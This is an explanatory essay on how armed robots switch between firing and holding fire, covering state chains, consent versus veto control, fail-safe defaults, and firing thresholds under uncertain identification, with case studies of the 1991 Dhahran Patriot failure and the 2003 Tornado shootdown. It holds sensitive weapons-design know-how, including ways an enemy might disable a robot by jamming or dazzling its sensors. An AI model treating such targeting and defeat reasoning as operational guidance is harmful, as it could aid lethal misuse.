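# Whether an armed robot's switch between firing and holding fire can fail safely, and how the switch is engineered

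## Firing modes, hold modes and what it means to fail safely

An armed robot is a vehicle, aircraft, boat or fixed mount that carries a weapon and has nobody aboard to fire it. A remote operator or an onboard computer controls it, or they share control. Most of the time the robot must not fire, but occasionally it is allowed to. Something has to switch it between these two states, and people can die if it switches at the wrong moment or fails to switch when it should.

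Air-defence crews have faced this problem for decades, because their guns and missiles often have to react faster than a person can, and ground forces are now beginning to face it too. On October 1, 2026 the acting Secretary of the US Army ordered faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and autonomous "fires" (attacks by guns, rockets and missiles) by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

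A hold state, or loosely a "do-not-kill" mode, is any state in which the weapon cannot or may not fire. A fire-enabled state is one in which the weapon may fire, on an operator's command or by itself. A mode transition is a change from one state to another, together with the conditions that permit or force it.

### Why there is no single kill switch

No real weapon has one switch with "kill" on one side and "do not kill" on the other. It has a chain of states. Names and order vary between weapons (some designs put standby before arming, so that the sensors can run while the gun is still blocked), but the usual chain looks like this:

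- Safe: something physical, such as a pin or an open circuit, stands between the firing signal and the round.
- Armed: someone has removed that block, so a firing signal would now work.
- Standby: the weapon has power and its sensors are searching, but it has no target.
- Ready: the weapon is tracking a target and pointing at it.
- Authorised: an entitled person has given permission to attack this target, or a class of targets that includes it, within stated limits.
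- Firing.
- Abort: a forced stop, after which the weapon stays blocked until someone clears it.

Only "authorised" and "firing" are fire-enabled. The other five are hold states. In "safe" and "abort" the weapon cannot fire. In "armed", "standby" and "ready" it could fire, but no person or program has yet permitted it to. A stray current in the firing circuit may therefore kill someone if the gun is in "ready", but has no effect if it is in "safe".

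The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive on weapons that select targets or help to select them, defines an "operating state" as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. A "state transition matrix" describes which states the system can move between. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change to the matrix may send the whole weapon back for operational testing. This seems right, because one added transition can open an untested route to firing. Transitions are also easy to add. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) lists the logic that enforces rules of engagement among the things that engineers can now change without touching the hardware, so two robots that look identical may have different routes to firing.

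### Weapons hold, weapons tight, weapons free

Above the machine's own states sits a layer of human orders. In air defence the main one is the weapons control status, which a commander declares for a particular area and time. The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) gives three:

- Weapons hold, the most restrictive: units fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority.
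- Weapons tight, the normal status: units fire only at targets they have identified as hostile under the current rules.
- Weapons free, the least restrictive: units may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

Moving from weapons tight to weapons free changes how a crew treats an aircraft it cannot identify. Under weapons tight the crew holds fire, but under weapons free it may shoot on the same radar picture.

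Weapons hold is the strictest status, but it is not quite a hold state, because the right of self-defence applies under every status. The Army words that right as a duty of commanders to protect "their forces and equipment". This is clear enough for a crew under attack. A robot has no life to defend, but it is equipment, so a commander could perhaps claim self-defence on its behalf even under weapons hold. The three short definitions leave this open, so anyone who programs "weapons hold" into a machine has to decide it.

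Orders for single engagements are a level below the general status. "Engage" directs or authorises an attack on a designated target. "Cease engagement", or "cease fire", stops the firing sequence against a target, but the unit may go on tracking it and missiles already in the air may continue. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, which also requires crews to stop missiles in flight from hitting, if technically possible. A designer who builds a single abort button has to decide which of these two stops it triggers. The choice hardly matters for a machine gun, because bullets can't be recalled, but for a missile or an attack drone it can determine whether someone is killed.

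No single person controls the switch. Authority to engage starts with the commander responsible for air defence across the theatre, who can delegate it. When air threats are imminent or a battle intensifies, that authority may pass down as far as the leader of an Avenger team, the crew of one truck-mounted missile launcher (U.S. Army, 2020).

### An imaginary robot

A hypothetical tracked robot with a machine gun guards the fence of a supply depot. Its operator sits in a shelter two kilometres away, watches through its cameras and sends it commands by radio. The robot's numbers are also invented, but none of its technology is unusual.

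| Transition | Who or what triggers it | What must be true | If the trigger never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe → armed | A soldier at the robot turns a key | Nobody stands in front of the gun; the self-test has passed | The gun cannot fire |
| Armed → standby | The operator switches on the sensors and the gun drive | The robot is inside its assigned area; the radio link works | The gun has no power to aim |
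| Standby → ready | Tracking software locks on to a moving object | The object is inside the permitted sector; the track is steady | The robot goes on searching |
| Ready → authorised | The operator approves that one track | The operator has identified the target as hostile under the orders in force | No shot |
| Authorised → firing | Fire-control software, once the aim settles | The track is still the same one; nobody else is in the line of fire; the approval is under ten seconds old | The approval lapses and the robot returns to ready |
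| Firing → ready | The end of a short burst | Nothing further | A separate timer cuts the firing current |
| Any state except safe → abort | The operator's stop button, or the robot's own fault detector | Nothing: no condition may block a stop | The robot stays as it is, and an authorised robot may fire |
| Abort → safe | A soldier at the robot turns the key back | Someone has found the cause of the stop and cleared the gun | The gun stays blocked |

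The last column matters most. A missing trigger on the way up the chain leaves the robot in a hold state, but a missing abort trigger leaves it in its current state, which may be fire-enabled. One broken radio can block both an approval and a stop command.

The ten-second limit on approvals is a partial answer, because permission expires even if the stop button's message doesn't reach the robot. The operator may still change his mind within those ten seconds and be unable to tell the robot.

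If the depot borrowed a weapons control status from air defence, it would apply to the fourth row. Under weapons tight, the row would stay the same. Under weapons free, "identified as hostile" would become "not identified as friendly". Under weapons hold, the operator could no longer approve a track on his own judgement, except in self-defence.

### Consent and veto

As drawn, the depot robot fires only if a human approves. This is called control by consent, or having a human in the loop. The alternative is control by veto, or having a human on the loop, in which the weapon fires unless a human stops it. An engineer can convert the robot from consent to veto by rewriting only the fourth row. The trigger becomes a five-second countdown in the software, and the condition becomes that the operator has not pressed stop.

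This small change from consent to veto reverses what the robot does when it receives no message from the operator. A robot that needs consent holds fire if the operator is distracted, asleep, dead or out of radio range, whereas one that fires unless vetoed will shoot. The same is true of any fault that keeps the operator's message from reaching the robot.

The case for accepting this is speed. An operator has to notice the target, judge it and respond, and an incoming rocket may not leave time for that, especially when twenty arrive together. The Department of Defense normally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that they target materiel (equipment, not people). The depot robot in veto mode would fall outside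 that exemption because its machine gun is aimed at people who approach the fence.

Armies used a version of this distinction for their own crews before anyone applied it to robots. In the U.S. Army's centralised mode of control, a higher headquarters must authorise each engagement, while in the decentralised mode it monitors the firing units and steps in only in exceptional cases.

### The American definitions

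The Department of Defense instead classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, after somebody has activated it, can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous one is intended, once activated, to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons formally belong to the autonomous class, but they resemble an intermediate category because operators can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

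The classification therefore depends largely on what counts as selecting a target. An operator who approves "those four tanks on the ridge" has selected a specific target group, so the weapon is semi-autonomous. An operator who approves "any tank of that type in the valley" has specified only a model of tank and left the machine to select the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to the hit. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous, provided that tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the chosen target.

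By these definitions, the depot robot is semi-autonomous under consent, even though software decides when the burst begins. Under veto, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The two sets of terms don't match exactly, because consent can mean approving a target some time before the shot, and a missile whose seeker drifts may be tracking something else by then.

The word "autonomous" has a second official meaning. The U.S. Army's air-defence manual uses it for operations that a human crew conducts when it has lost all contact with headquarters, whether or not a machine selects anything.

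The directive's definitions may soon change. The 2012 version, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, said "human operator" where the 2023 text says "operator", but this matters little because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. A larger revision is due because President Trump signed a memorandum on June 5, 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* gives the deadline as 90 days, with annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no successor seems to have been published by early October. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update that keeps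 the present framework.

### Fail-safe, fail-silent, fail-operational

Safety engineers distinguish designs by what the system does after a fault.

When part of a fail-safe system breaks, the system goes into the state its designers judge least harmful. In an old mechanical railway signal, a wire pulls the arm to "clear". If the wire snaps, the arm's weight returns it to "stop", which delays trains but prevents a collision.

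In a fail-silent design, a faulty part stops sending anything, so it cannot send false data. On the shared data network in many cars, each node counts its own transmission errors and disconnects itself when the count passes a limit. The other nodes lose its data, but it can no longer corrupt theirs.

A fail-operational design keeps working after a fault, because stopping would itself be dangerous. For example, an airliner with electronic flight controls can't safely shut them down in flight, so it carries several flight-control computers, and when one fails the others keep controlling the aircraft.

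A machine usually needs more than one of these failure behaviors. Suppose the depot robot's designers want its gun to be fail-safe, with every fault leading to abort. Its target-recognition software should then be fail-silent, reporting nothing when it detects an internal error. But the abort channel has to be fail-operational, so that it can still stop the gun after a fault. Whether fail-silence is safe also depends on how the receiving system is designed to respond to silence. A broken operator's console that goes silent is harmless under consent, because the robot can't fire without approval, but under veto its silence counts as permission.

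### Wrongful fire and wrongful hold

Judging which failure does the "least harm" requires knowing the possible harms, and for a weapon the two main ones are wrongful fire and wrongful hold. Wrongful fire is an attack on a person or object that should not have been attacked, such as the depot robot shooting a returning patrol. Wrongful hold is a failure to fire when firing was needed and permitted, as when an approval never arrives and the robot holds fire while an attacker cuts through the fence and shoots the guards.

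The Department of Defense's nearest term for wrongful fire is "unintended engagement", which covers the use of force against people or things that no commander or operator meant to attack. Read literally, it is slightly narrower than wrongful fire because it can leave out deaths caused by mistaken identity. An operator who mistakes a patrol for raiders and approves firing on it did, in a sense, intend to hit those people.

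The directive has no matching term for wrongful hold, but it plainly takes the problem into account. It explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, not reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A robot that never left "safe" would never fire wrongly, but it would be useless as a weapon. With sensors and operators of a given quality, stricter conditions in the table reduce wrongful shots but increase wrongful holds.

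### Four ways the switch fails

The Department of Defense's long list of causes of failure ranges from coding errors to decoys and jamming. Four kinds of problem directly affect the switch, and each involves a different part of the depot robot's table.

Wrong identification can make a condition for firing appear to be met when it is not. For example, the operator may approve a track as hostile when the people at the fence are friends or civilians, even though every device works as designed. An interlock that checks only whether an approval exists will not catch this error.

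An operator can be wrong about which mode the robot is in, even when every mode works as the table describes. He may think the robot needs his consent to fire, and take his time over an ambiguous figure while the countdown runs. This danger exists on any weapon with more than one setting, including the Patriot missile system, which has automatic and semi-automatic modes. It is presumably why the directive asks for transparent feedback on system status.

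Lost link means that the robot and operator can no longer exchange messages reliably. Messages that would trigger a switch between firing and holding fire can be lost in both directions, so someone must decide beforehand what the machine does next. American air-defence crews who lose communications fall back on the latest published rules of engagement.

Authorisation is stale when it remains in force in the machine after the facts or orders that justified it have changed. For example, the operator approves firing on a man with a rifle, and four seconds later the man drops it and raises his hands. The approval is still within its ten-second limit, and every condition in the table is still met. On a robot without that limit, a commander might approve attacks on anything that moves in a sector overnight, and the approval could still be in force when a relief column drives through at dawn.

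## Whether holding fire is always the safe state

The obvious protection against these failures is to make the weapon hold fire whenever something goes wrong. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends a similar approach, with an abort function that puts an unmanned system into a safe state and an automatic change to a preconfigured safe state after any safety-related failure. A single fixed response is attractive because engineers don't have to foresee every fault. The weapon would hold fire whether a wire snapped, its memory was corrupted or its operator died.

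The argument for making that response a hold state has four premises:

1. The weapon has a state in which it harms nobody.
2. It can reach that state in time from every other state.
3. Something or someone notices the fault.
4. Holding fire costs less than firing wrongly.

For many weapons, holding fire allows somebody to be harmed, so the argument needs a premise comparing that harm with the harm of firing. If holding fire harmed nobody, the premise would be unnecessary.

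### Defensive weapons and the failure at Dhahran

With its gun blocked, the depot robot is nearly harmless on a quiet night. But a defensive weapon that holds fire during an attack does nothing to stop the incoming missile. The US Department of Defense allows for this by defining a safe state as one whose risk is acceptable for the current mode and environment. In its example, "weapons armed" is unsafe during transport but safe while engaging a target, "except to the enemy".

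The best-documented case of harm from a weapon that did not fire is the failure of a Patriot missile-defense system at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud (a short-range ballistic missile) hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, the attack wounded another 97 people, and no Patriot missile was launched at the Scud. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced the cause in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

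A Patriot radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that looks like a Scud, the software predicts where the object will be next and marks out a window there, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the window, the software confirms it as a Scud and tracks it. The software ignores everything outside the window to save computing effort.

The prediction depends on the object's speed and on the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software had to convert that count into seconds using registers only 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so every tick came out short by a little under a ten-millionth of a second. An hour has 36,000 ticks and a hundred hours have 3.6 million. GAO calculated how the error grew:

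| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift is the clock error multiplied by the target's speed, which here was about 2,000 metres a second. Israeli crews had measured a 20 percent shift after eight hours, which implies a window about 275 metres across. The target should be at the centre of the window, so it falls outside once the shift reaches half the width, after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery, the unit guarding Dhahran Air Base, had been running for more than 100 hours, and its window had shifted by about two and a half times its width. The radar searched the wrong part of the sky for the Scud, so the software never confirmed a target and the battery did not engage.

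The Army had several chances to prevent this. Patriot's designers had expected it to face slower aircraft in Europe and to run for only a few hours at one site. The Israeli data reached the project office on February 11, but officials assumed that other users weren't running their systems for eight hours at a time, and they didn't work out when the error would become disabling. They released corrected software on February 16, but it didn't reach Dhahran until February 26, the day after the attack. Crews could have reset the clock by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, but the warning officials sent them on February 21 about "very long run times" didn't say how long that was.

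Dhahran is strong evidence that a weapon's failure to fire can be deadly, but weaker evidence of how many lives firing would have saved. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two principal documents did not support the project manager's claim that Patriot succeeded against 70 percent of Scuds. A later press account, The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), puts the rate at 5 to 10 percent. If an interception would have saved everyone in the barracks, firing would have saved about 20 lives on average at the claimed rate, and one to three at the lower rate.

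A fail-safe rule did not cause the deaths either, because no fault detector ordered Alpha Battery to hold fire. A monitor that detected the drift and forced a restart at a quiet moment would probably have restored the battery's tracking. Holding fire for ninety seconds does little harm between attacks but may be fatal during one. Whether a hold state is harmless therefore depends on when the weapon enters it.

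Armed forces have long built equipment on the assumption that shutting down can be worse than continuing to run. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a training text for electronics technicians, describes a switch that bypasses a computer's overheating protection so that it keeps running in battle. Because that switch puts the computer at risk rather than people in front of a gun, it is no precedent for bypassing a firing interlock. Sofia and colleagues argue more broadly that halting suits many civilian machines, but that defence forces often prefer degraded operation because inaction can itself be a mission failure. They also want autonomous systems to be able to abort a mission on their own when communications fail. A designer can satisfy both demands only by deciding, for each fault, whether the system should keep operating or abort.

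### Munitions past the point of no return

Research on self-driving cars offers an exact version of the premise about reaching safety in time. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, survey how such cars deal with faults and sudden hazards. They call a fallback policy fail-safe if there is some finite step *K* for which two things hold:

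- At every step from 0 to *K*, the car is in a safe state.
- From step *K* onwards, it stays in a "minimal risk condition", such as standing on the hard shoulder.

The path to the safe state therefore has to be safe too. The survey also defines an "inevitable failure set", the set of all states from which the car will crash whatever the controller does. Detecting the fault once the car is in one of those states can't prevent the crash. Even outside them, a proof that the car can stop safely usually assumes that other drivers behave as modelled. If they don't, the emergency manoeuvre may itself cause a collision.

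A munition in flight enters its inevitable failure set, the states from which no action can prevent failure, at the point of no return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles with a warhead until someone assigns it a target, is diving at 50 metres a second when civilians appear beside the target. It has to land at least 80 metres away to spare them, and it can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared. From *d* = ½*at*², the turn takes √(2 × 80 / 10) = 4 seconds. The operator needs another two seconds to notice the civilians, press stop and get the message through. Stopping the attack can therefore spare the civilians only if they appear at least six seconds before impact, when the munition is still 300 metres away. Halving the operator's delay would shorten that distance by only 50 metres.

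Steering away also requires a safe place for the munition to come down, and the ground 80 metres to the side may hold a school. If the operator can disarm the warhead in flight, he has until about 100 metres from impact to notice the civilians, because the munition no longer needs to turn. But the falling airframe can still injure someone, and it leaves explosive on the ground. Detonating the munition in the air scatters fragments over anyone below. Each of these may be far better than hitting the civilians, but none is a hold state in the way a locked gun is.

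A munition that circles before diving can hold fire only until its battery runs out. Planners can prepare for that by choosing an alternative recovery point. A US Department of Defense guide recommends that operators be able to set such points before or during a mission. For a munition that cannot land, an empty field could serve as one, but the field is a safe default only while it remains within range and empty. The guide also recommends that operators be able to abort a mission, but only "if appropriate and feasible".

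A machine can also be past an easy stopping point with nothing in the air. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a proposal for supervising robots after deployment, take the example of a robot lifting a patient from bed to wheelchair. Withdrawing its authorisation halfway may cause the very injury that the rule exists to prevent. They therefore separate withdrawing authority from physically stopping, and have the robot go through stages:

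- It switches to a restricted fallback mode and slows down.
- It brings the current action to a safe intermediate point, for example with the patient back in a supported position.
- It asks a qualified human to take over.
- If nobody does so within a set time, it makes a controlled stop.

A breach of a hard safety limit, such as a collision, can still trigger an immediate stop at any point. No experiments support the proposal yet, but the distinction also applies to weapons. Suppose two guards are dragging a wounded colleague across open ground because the depot robot is covering them, and one of its cameras fails. If the robot goes straight to abort, it strands three people who would have stayed behind a wall if they had known they would lose cover.

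The comparison with the lifting robot is weaker here, because finishing a lift means supporting a patient for a few more seconds, while finishing a covering task may mean shooting more people with a machine that has just reported a fault. The depot's designers could reasonably let the robot finish after it loses a spare camera, provided the operator still approves every target, but not after a fault in the software that distinguishes guards from raiders. Even when the robot simply stops, it should cut the firing current at once but brake the gun mount under power, so that the barrel doesn't swing across the guards.

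### Faults that nobody notices

A fail-safe response cannot begin until something detects the fault. At Dhahran the computer kept running, and the crew had no indication that it was searching the wrong part of the sky. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and GAO found that American commanders had declined to use external ones for fear that they would shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, and the data revealed the drift. In avoiding the risk of an unplanned hold, the Americans gave up a means of discovering that their batteries were losing the ability to fire.

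A silent fault can also contribute to wrongful fire. In March 2003 a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, after the aircraft didn't answer an IFF query (identification friend or foe, a coded radio exchange that identifies friendly craft). British investigators, quoted by The Register, thought a power failure was the most likely reason. They noted that the cockpit might not display some failures of that kind, which would have left the airmen no reason to turn back or call for help. The missing reply helped lead the Patriot software to classify the aircraft as an enemy missile, and the crew couldn't tell a friendly aircraft with broken IFF from an enemy.

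Zheng and colleagues argue that real faults are typically gradual or ambiguous, as when a sensor slowly loses its calibration. Methods for switching to a fallback often assume instead that a monitor recognises a fault the instant it begins. When it doesn't, the controller reacts late or flips back and forth between normal and fallback modes. Guards could not plan around a gun that kept switching between "ready" and "abort" during a raid.

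A more sensitive detector catches drift earlier but raises more false alarms, and each false alarm on a weapon could cause a wrongful hold. Eide and Holt suggest quarantining a single bad performance reading until a repeat reading or a check of its origin confirms it, but not delaying the response to breaches of hard limits. The quarantine seems sensible for a drifting camera on the depot robot, but it would be reckless for the robot's "track is still the same one" check, because the robot could fire a burst while waiting for confirmation.

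The US Department of Defense advises operators to consider an unmanned system unsafe until they can verify a safe state. That protects a soldier who walks up to a robot, but not the people who rely on the robot to fire. The matching rule for them would be to assume that a weapon can't defend them until a test shows that it can. Suppose a hidden fault disables the depot robot once in every 1,000 hours on average. If guards test the robot every 24 hours, each fault goes unnoticed for about 12 hours, so the robot is out of action without their knowledge about 1.2 percent of the time. Testing every two hours cuts this to 0.1 percent, but each test takes the gun out of service for a while.

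### The enemy who triggers the default

Suppose the depot robot detects every fault and reaches its hold state within a tenth of a second. An enemy who knows this can disarm it by causing a fault, for example by jamming the radio link, shining a bright light into the cameras or sending false data to the fault detector.

Ordinary reliability figures are calculated as if faults and attacks were independent, so they don't reflect the risk that raiders will cause a fault to disarm the robot. If the robot is out of action one percent of the time and raids come at random, it will be disarmed in about one raid in a hundred. If raiders can cause the fault themselves and succeed nine times in ten, it will be disarmed in ninety raids in a hundred, even though its record on the test range would look the same.

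Eide and Holt see the same danger in civilian robots, where falsified signals could force a dangerous stop or hide a real problem. They call for redundant monitors that check one another and for oversight of the monitoring data itself. These measures help against forged fault reports but do much less against a dazzled camera, because its fault report is true.

Holding fire by default lets an enemy who can cause a fault choose when the gun stops firing, but firing by default is worse because it may let the enemy choose whom the gun hits. If the robot kept firing on its own after losing its cameras or its operator, the enemy could cause the fault just as a friendly patrol returned to the gate.

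Defenders of holding fire by default reply that a disarmed weapon is a military loss, not a harm to bystanders. The army can prepare for the robot failing to fire by adding a second gun, a stronger fence or guards with rifles. A farmer walking past the depot can't take similar precautions against a mistaken shot and never agreed to the risk. This reply seems right for the depot robot. It is even stronger for attack weapons, because when a loitering munition fails to attack a tank it should have hit, its owner has usually lost one munition and one opportunity.

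The case for treating holding fire as the safe state is weakest for weapons that protect other people. Patriot batteries in the Gulf War defended citizens as well as troops and bases, according to GAO, so a battery that held fire could have left bystanders to die. An engineer who chooses the default for a city's air defences has to count those deaths, even if the enemy is to blame for them and killing is morally different from failing to prevent a killing. How sure a crew must be before it fires also depends on weighing the harm of firing wrongly against the harm of holding fire. Designers of nuclear weapons face an extreme form of this trade-off in the "always/never" requirement, under which a weapon must always work on proper orders and never otherwise.

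Eide and Holt let their system restrict a robot automatically but require a human to confirm any widening of its powers, reasoning that a restriction is recoverable. That is true for most robots. But if a weapon defending a barracks is restricted during a missile attack, lifting the restriction after the missile lands is too late to prevent the harm.

### Safe defaults by type of weapon

A weapon can have a safe default at one stage of an engagement and lose it a minute later, so a designer has to find the stage at which no safe default remains. For defensive weapons, this depends partly on whether another weapon can take over. A battery can safely shut down if a working neighbour covers the same sector, but if the last gun protecting a ship from an incoming missile shuts down, the ship is left undefended.

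| Weapon | Does a safe default exist? | When is it lost? |
|---|---|---|
| Static air defence | Yes, between attacks or while another battery covers the same area | When an incoming missile is too close for anyone else to stop it; for an interceptor already launched, when the crew can no longer divert or destroy it |
| Ship's gun | Usually, against boats that the ship can avoid or warn off; not when the gun is the last defence against a missile | When the missile has passed the ship's other defences; for each shell, at the muzzle |
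| Ground robot | Usually: it can block its gun and stand still | When people have exposed themselves in reliance on its fire; for each bullet, at the muzzle |
| Loitering munition | Yes, before launch; in flight, only while it can circle or reach empty ground | When its battery can no longer carry it to empty ground, or in the dive, once it is too late to steer away or disarm the warhead |

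## When the target cannot be identified with certainty

A weapon can have no faults, and a sensible default for every fault that might occur, and still fire at the wrong target. A working radar may show a friendly jet and an enemy missile as nearly identical moving points. At night, the depot robot's camera may not distinguish a raider from a guard returning late. The operator or the software then has to decide whether to fire based on a probability.

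### The firing threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, given everything the crew and the machine know about it. Firing is a mistake if the track is friendly, and holding fire is a mistake if it is hostile, so the average costs are:

- Firing: (1 − *p*) × C(wrongful fire)
- Holding fire: *p* × C(wrongful hold)

Firing is the better choice when the first cost is smaller than the second. Rearranging that condition gives the rule, which is to fire only if

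*p* > C(wrongful fire) / (C(wrongful fire) + C(wrongful hold))

If wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire are equally bad, the threshold for firing is a 50 percent probability that the target is valid. If wrongly firing is four times as bad, the threshold is 80 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99 percent.

No engineer can measure how much worse it is to kill a friend or a bystander than to let an attacker through. But anyone who fires on an uncertain target is giving the two errors some relative weight, stated or not. A crew that fires when it is 60 percent sure the target is hostile is treating wrongly firing as at most one and a half times as bad as wrongly holding fire, a ratio its commander might not endorse if asked.

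The threshold also depends on how likely the shot is to hit. Suppose an interceptor hits a friendly jet nine times in ten but a ballistic missile only one time in ten, the top of the range The Register gave for Patriot's performance in 1991. On average, firing at a real missile then prevents a tenth of the harm it would do, while firing at a friendly jet does nine-tenths of the harm of a certain hit. With wrongful fire still weighted four to one, the threshold becomes 3.6 / (3.6 + 0.1), or about 97 percent. A crew with a poor interceptor should therefore demand better identification before it fires, though its instinct may be to demand less.

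A robot defending only itself should also have a high threshold for firing, because if it wrongly holds fire, at most the robot is lost. Larry Lewis, an analyst whose work on the 2003 Patriot incidents is discussed in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, recommends "tactical patience" for this reason, in which the machine accepts more danger and moves closer for a better look. This seems right for the depot robot when it is alone at its fence, but much less attractive when it is covering guards in the open, since they would share the danger.

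### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The probability that a "hostile" label is correct depends heavily on what else is in the sky. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending. The board put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1.

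Suppose the software labels every real missile "hostile" and also gives that label to a friendly aircraft on one sortie in 10,000. Both this rate and the four-to-one weighting of the two errors are illustrative. The campaign then produces nine correct "hostile" labels and 4.1 false ones, so about 69 percent are right, which is below the 80 percent threshold. A crew that fired on every such label would fire too readily by its own standard, even though the software handles 99.99 percent of friendly sorties correctly.

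To reach 80 percent, the software could make no more than 2.25 false calls in the whole campaign, or one in about 18,000 sorties. Testers would need about 55,000 friendly sorties without a false call to show with 95 percent confidence that it met this standard, which is more than the coalition flew.

The results in 2003 were close to the invented numbers. Patriots engaged all nine enemy missiles, but also fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three people. Nine of the eleven engagements, or 82 percent, were against real enemies, and one more mistake would have lowered that figure to 75 percent. The comparison is rough because it counts only the times Patriots fired, and crews may have received other false labels that they didn't act on.

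The same software would work very well in a heavy raid. With 30 incoming missiles and 100 friendly sorties, it would produce an average of 0.01 false alarms, and nearly every "hostile" label would be correct. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation and its crews' training to trust the software suited heavy missile attacks like this but were poorly suited to Iraq. It recommended giving operators more control. A better estimate of the traffic mix would also help, because evidence that justifies a shot during a raid may not justify one an hour later.

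### What silence from IFF proves

In identification friend or foe, a valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the absence of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. A friendly aircraft may seem silent because its transponder has failed or carries the wrong codes, because the radio exchange didn't get through, or because the equipment that sends the question is faulty.

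Suppose that every enemy missile is silent, and so are 2 percent of friendly aircraft. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. The starting odds that a track was hostile in Iraq were 9 to 41,000, so silence raises them to 450 to 41,000. The chance that the silent track is hostile is still only about 1.1 percent. If 10 percent of friendly aircraft fail to answer, the chance drops to about 0.2 percent.

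The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4, the encrypted version of IFF then in use, "performed very poorly" in Iraq. Many training exercises had already shown the problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it properly. Poor IFF harms friendly aircraft because they fail to reply more often, and because a missing reply then gives the crew less information for deciding whether to shoot.

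A friendly aircraft's IFF reply works as a veto on the shot. Like the depot robot in veto mode, the system treats a missing message as permission. Weapons tight is meant to prevent this, but it still allows crews to fire in self-defence, and in two well-documented cases crews who thought they were under attack fired on silent or unidentified friends.

### The Tornado over Kuwait, March 2003

Late on March 22, 2003, a US Army Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The jet was the second of a pair and had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when the missile hit.

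The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot system mistook the aircraft for a missile. Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. One class was the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. The programmed criteria for that class were very broad because they covered many different missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it started descending towards its base. The Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

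The crew's IFF query got no answer, although ground staff had tested the aircraft's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working. A British air-defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault, and there is evidence that the navigator checked his switches at the proper times. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the IFF had a fault, probably the hidden power failure already mentioned.

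A second form of IFF might have saved them. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this might explain the missing codes. The lack of equipment also left the crew without a wider picture of the airspace, which would have made it easier to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

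The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after the software classified it. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

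American and British investigators emphasized different causes. US Central Command blamed the transponder failure for the misidentification and found no negligence by the crew, who had fired in "perceived self-defense", as the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules in force and that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, but it also listed the rules themselves, the classification criteria, the training and the planning of air routes as contributory factors. The British list is more useful to a designer because transponders will sometimes fail, and a weapon whose safety depends on every friendly aircraft replying will eventually shoot one down.

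One British recommendation was that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off. Another was that a cockpit warning appear in every IFF failure mode. Both would alert someone to an IFF failure before a missile crew had to interpret the lack of a reply.

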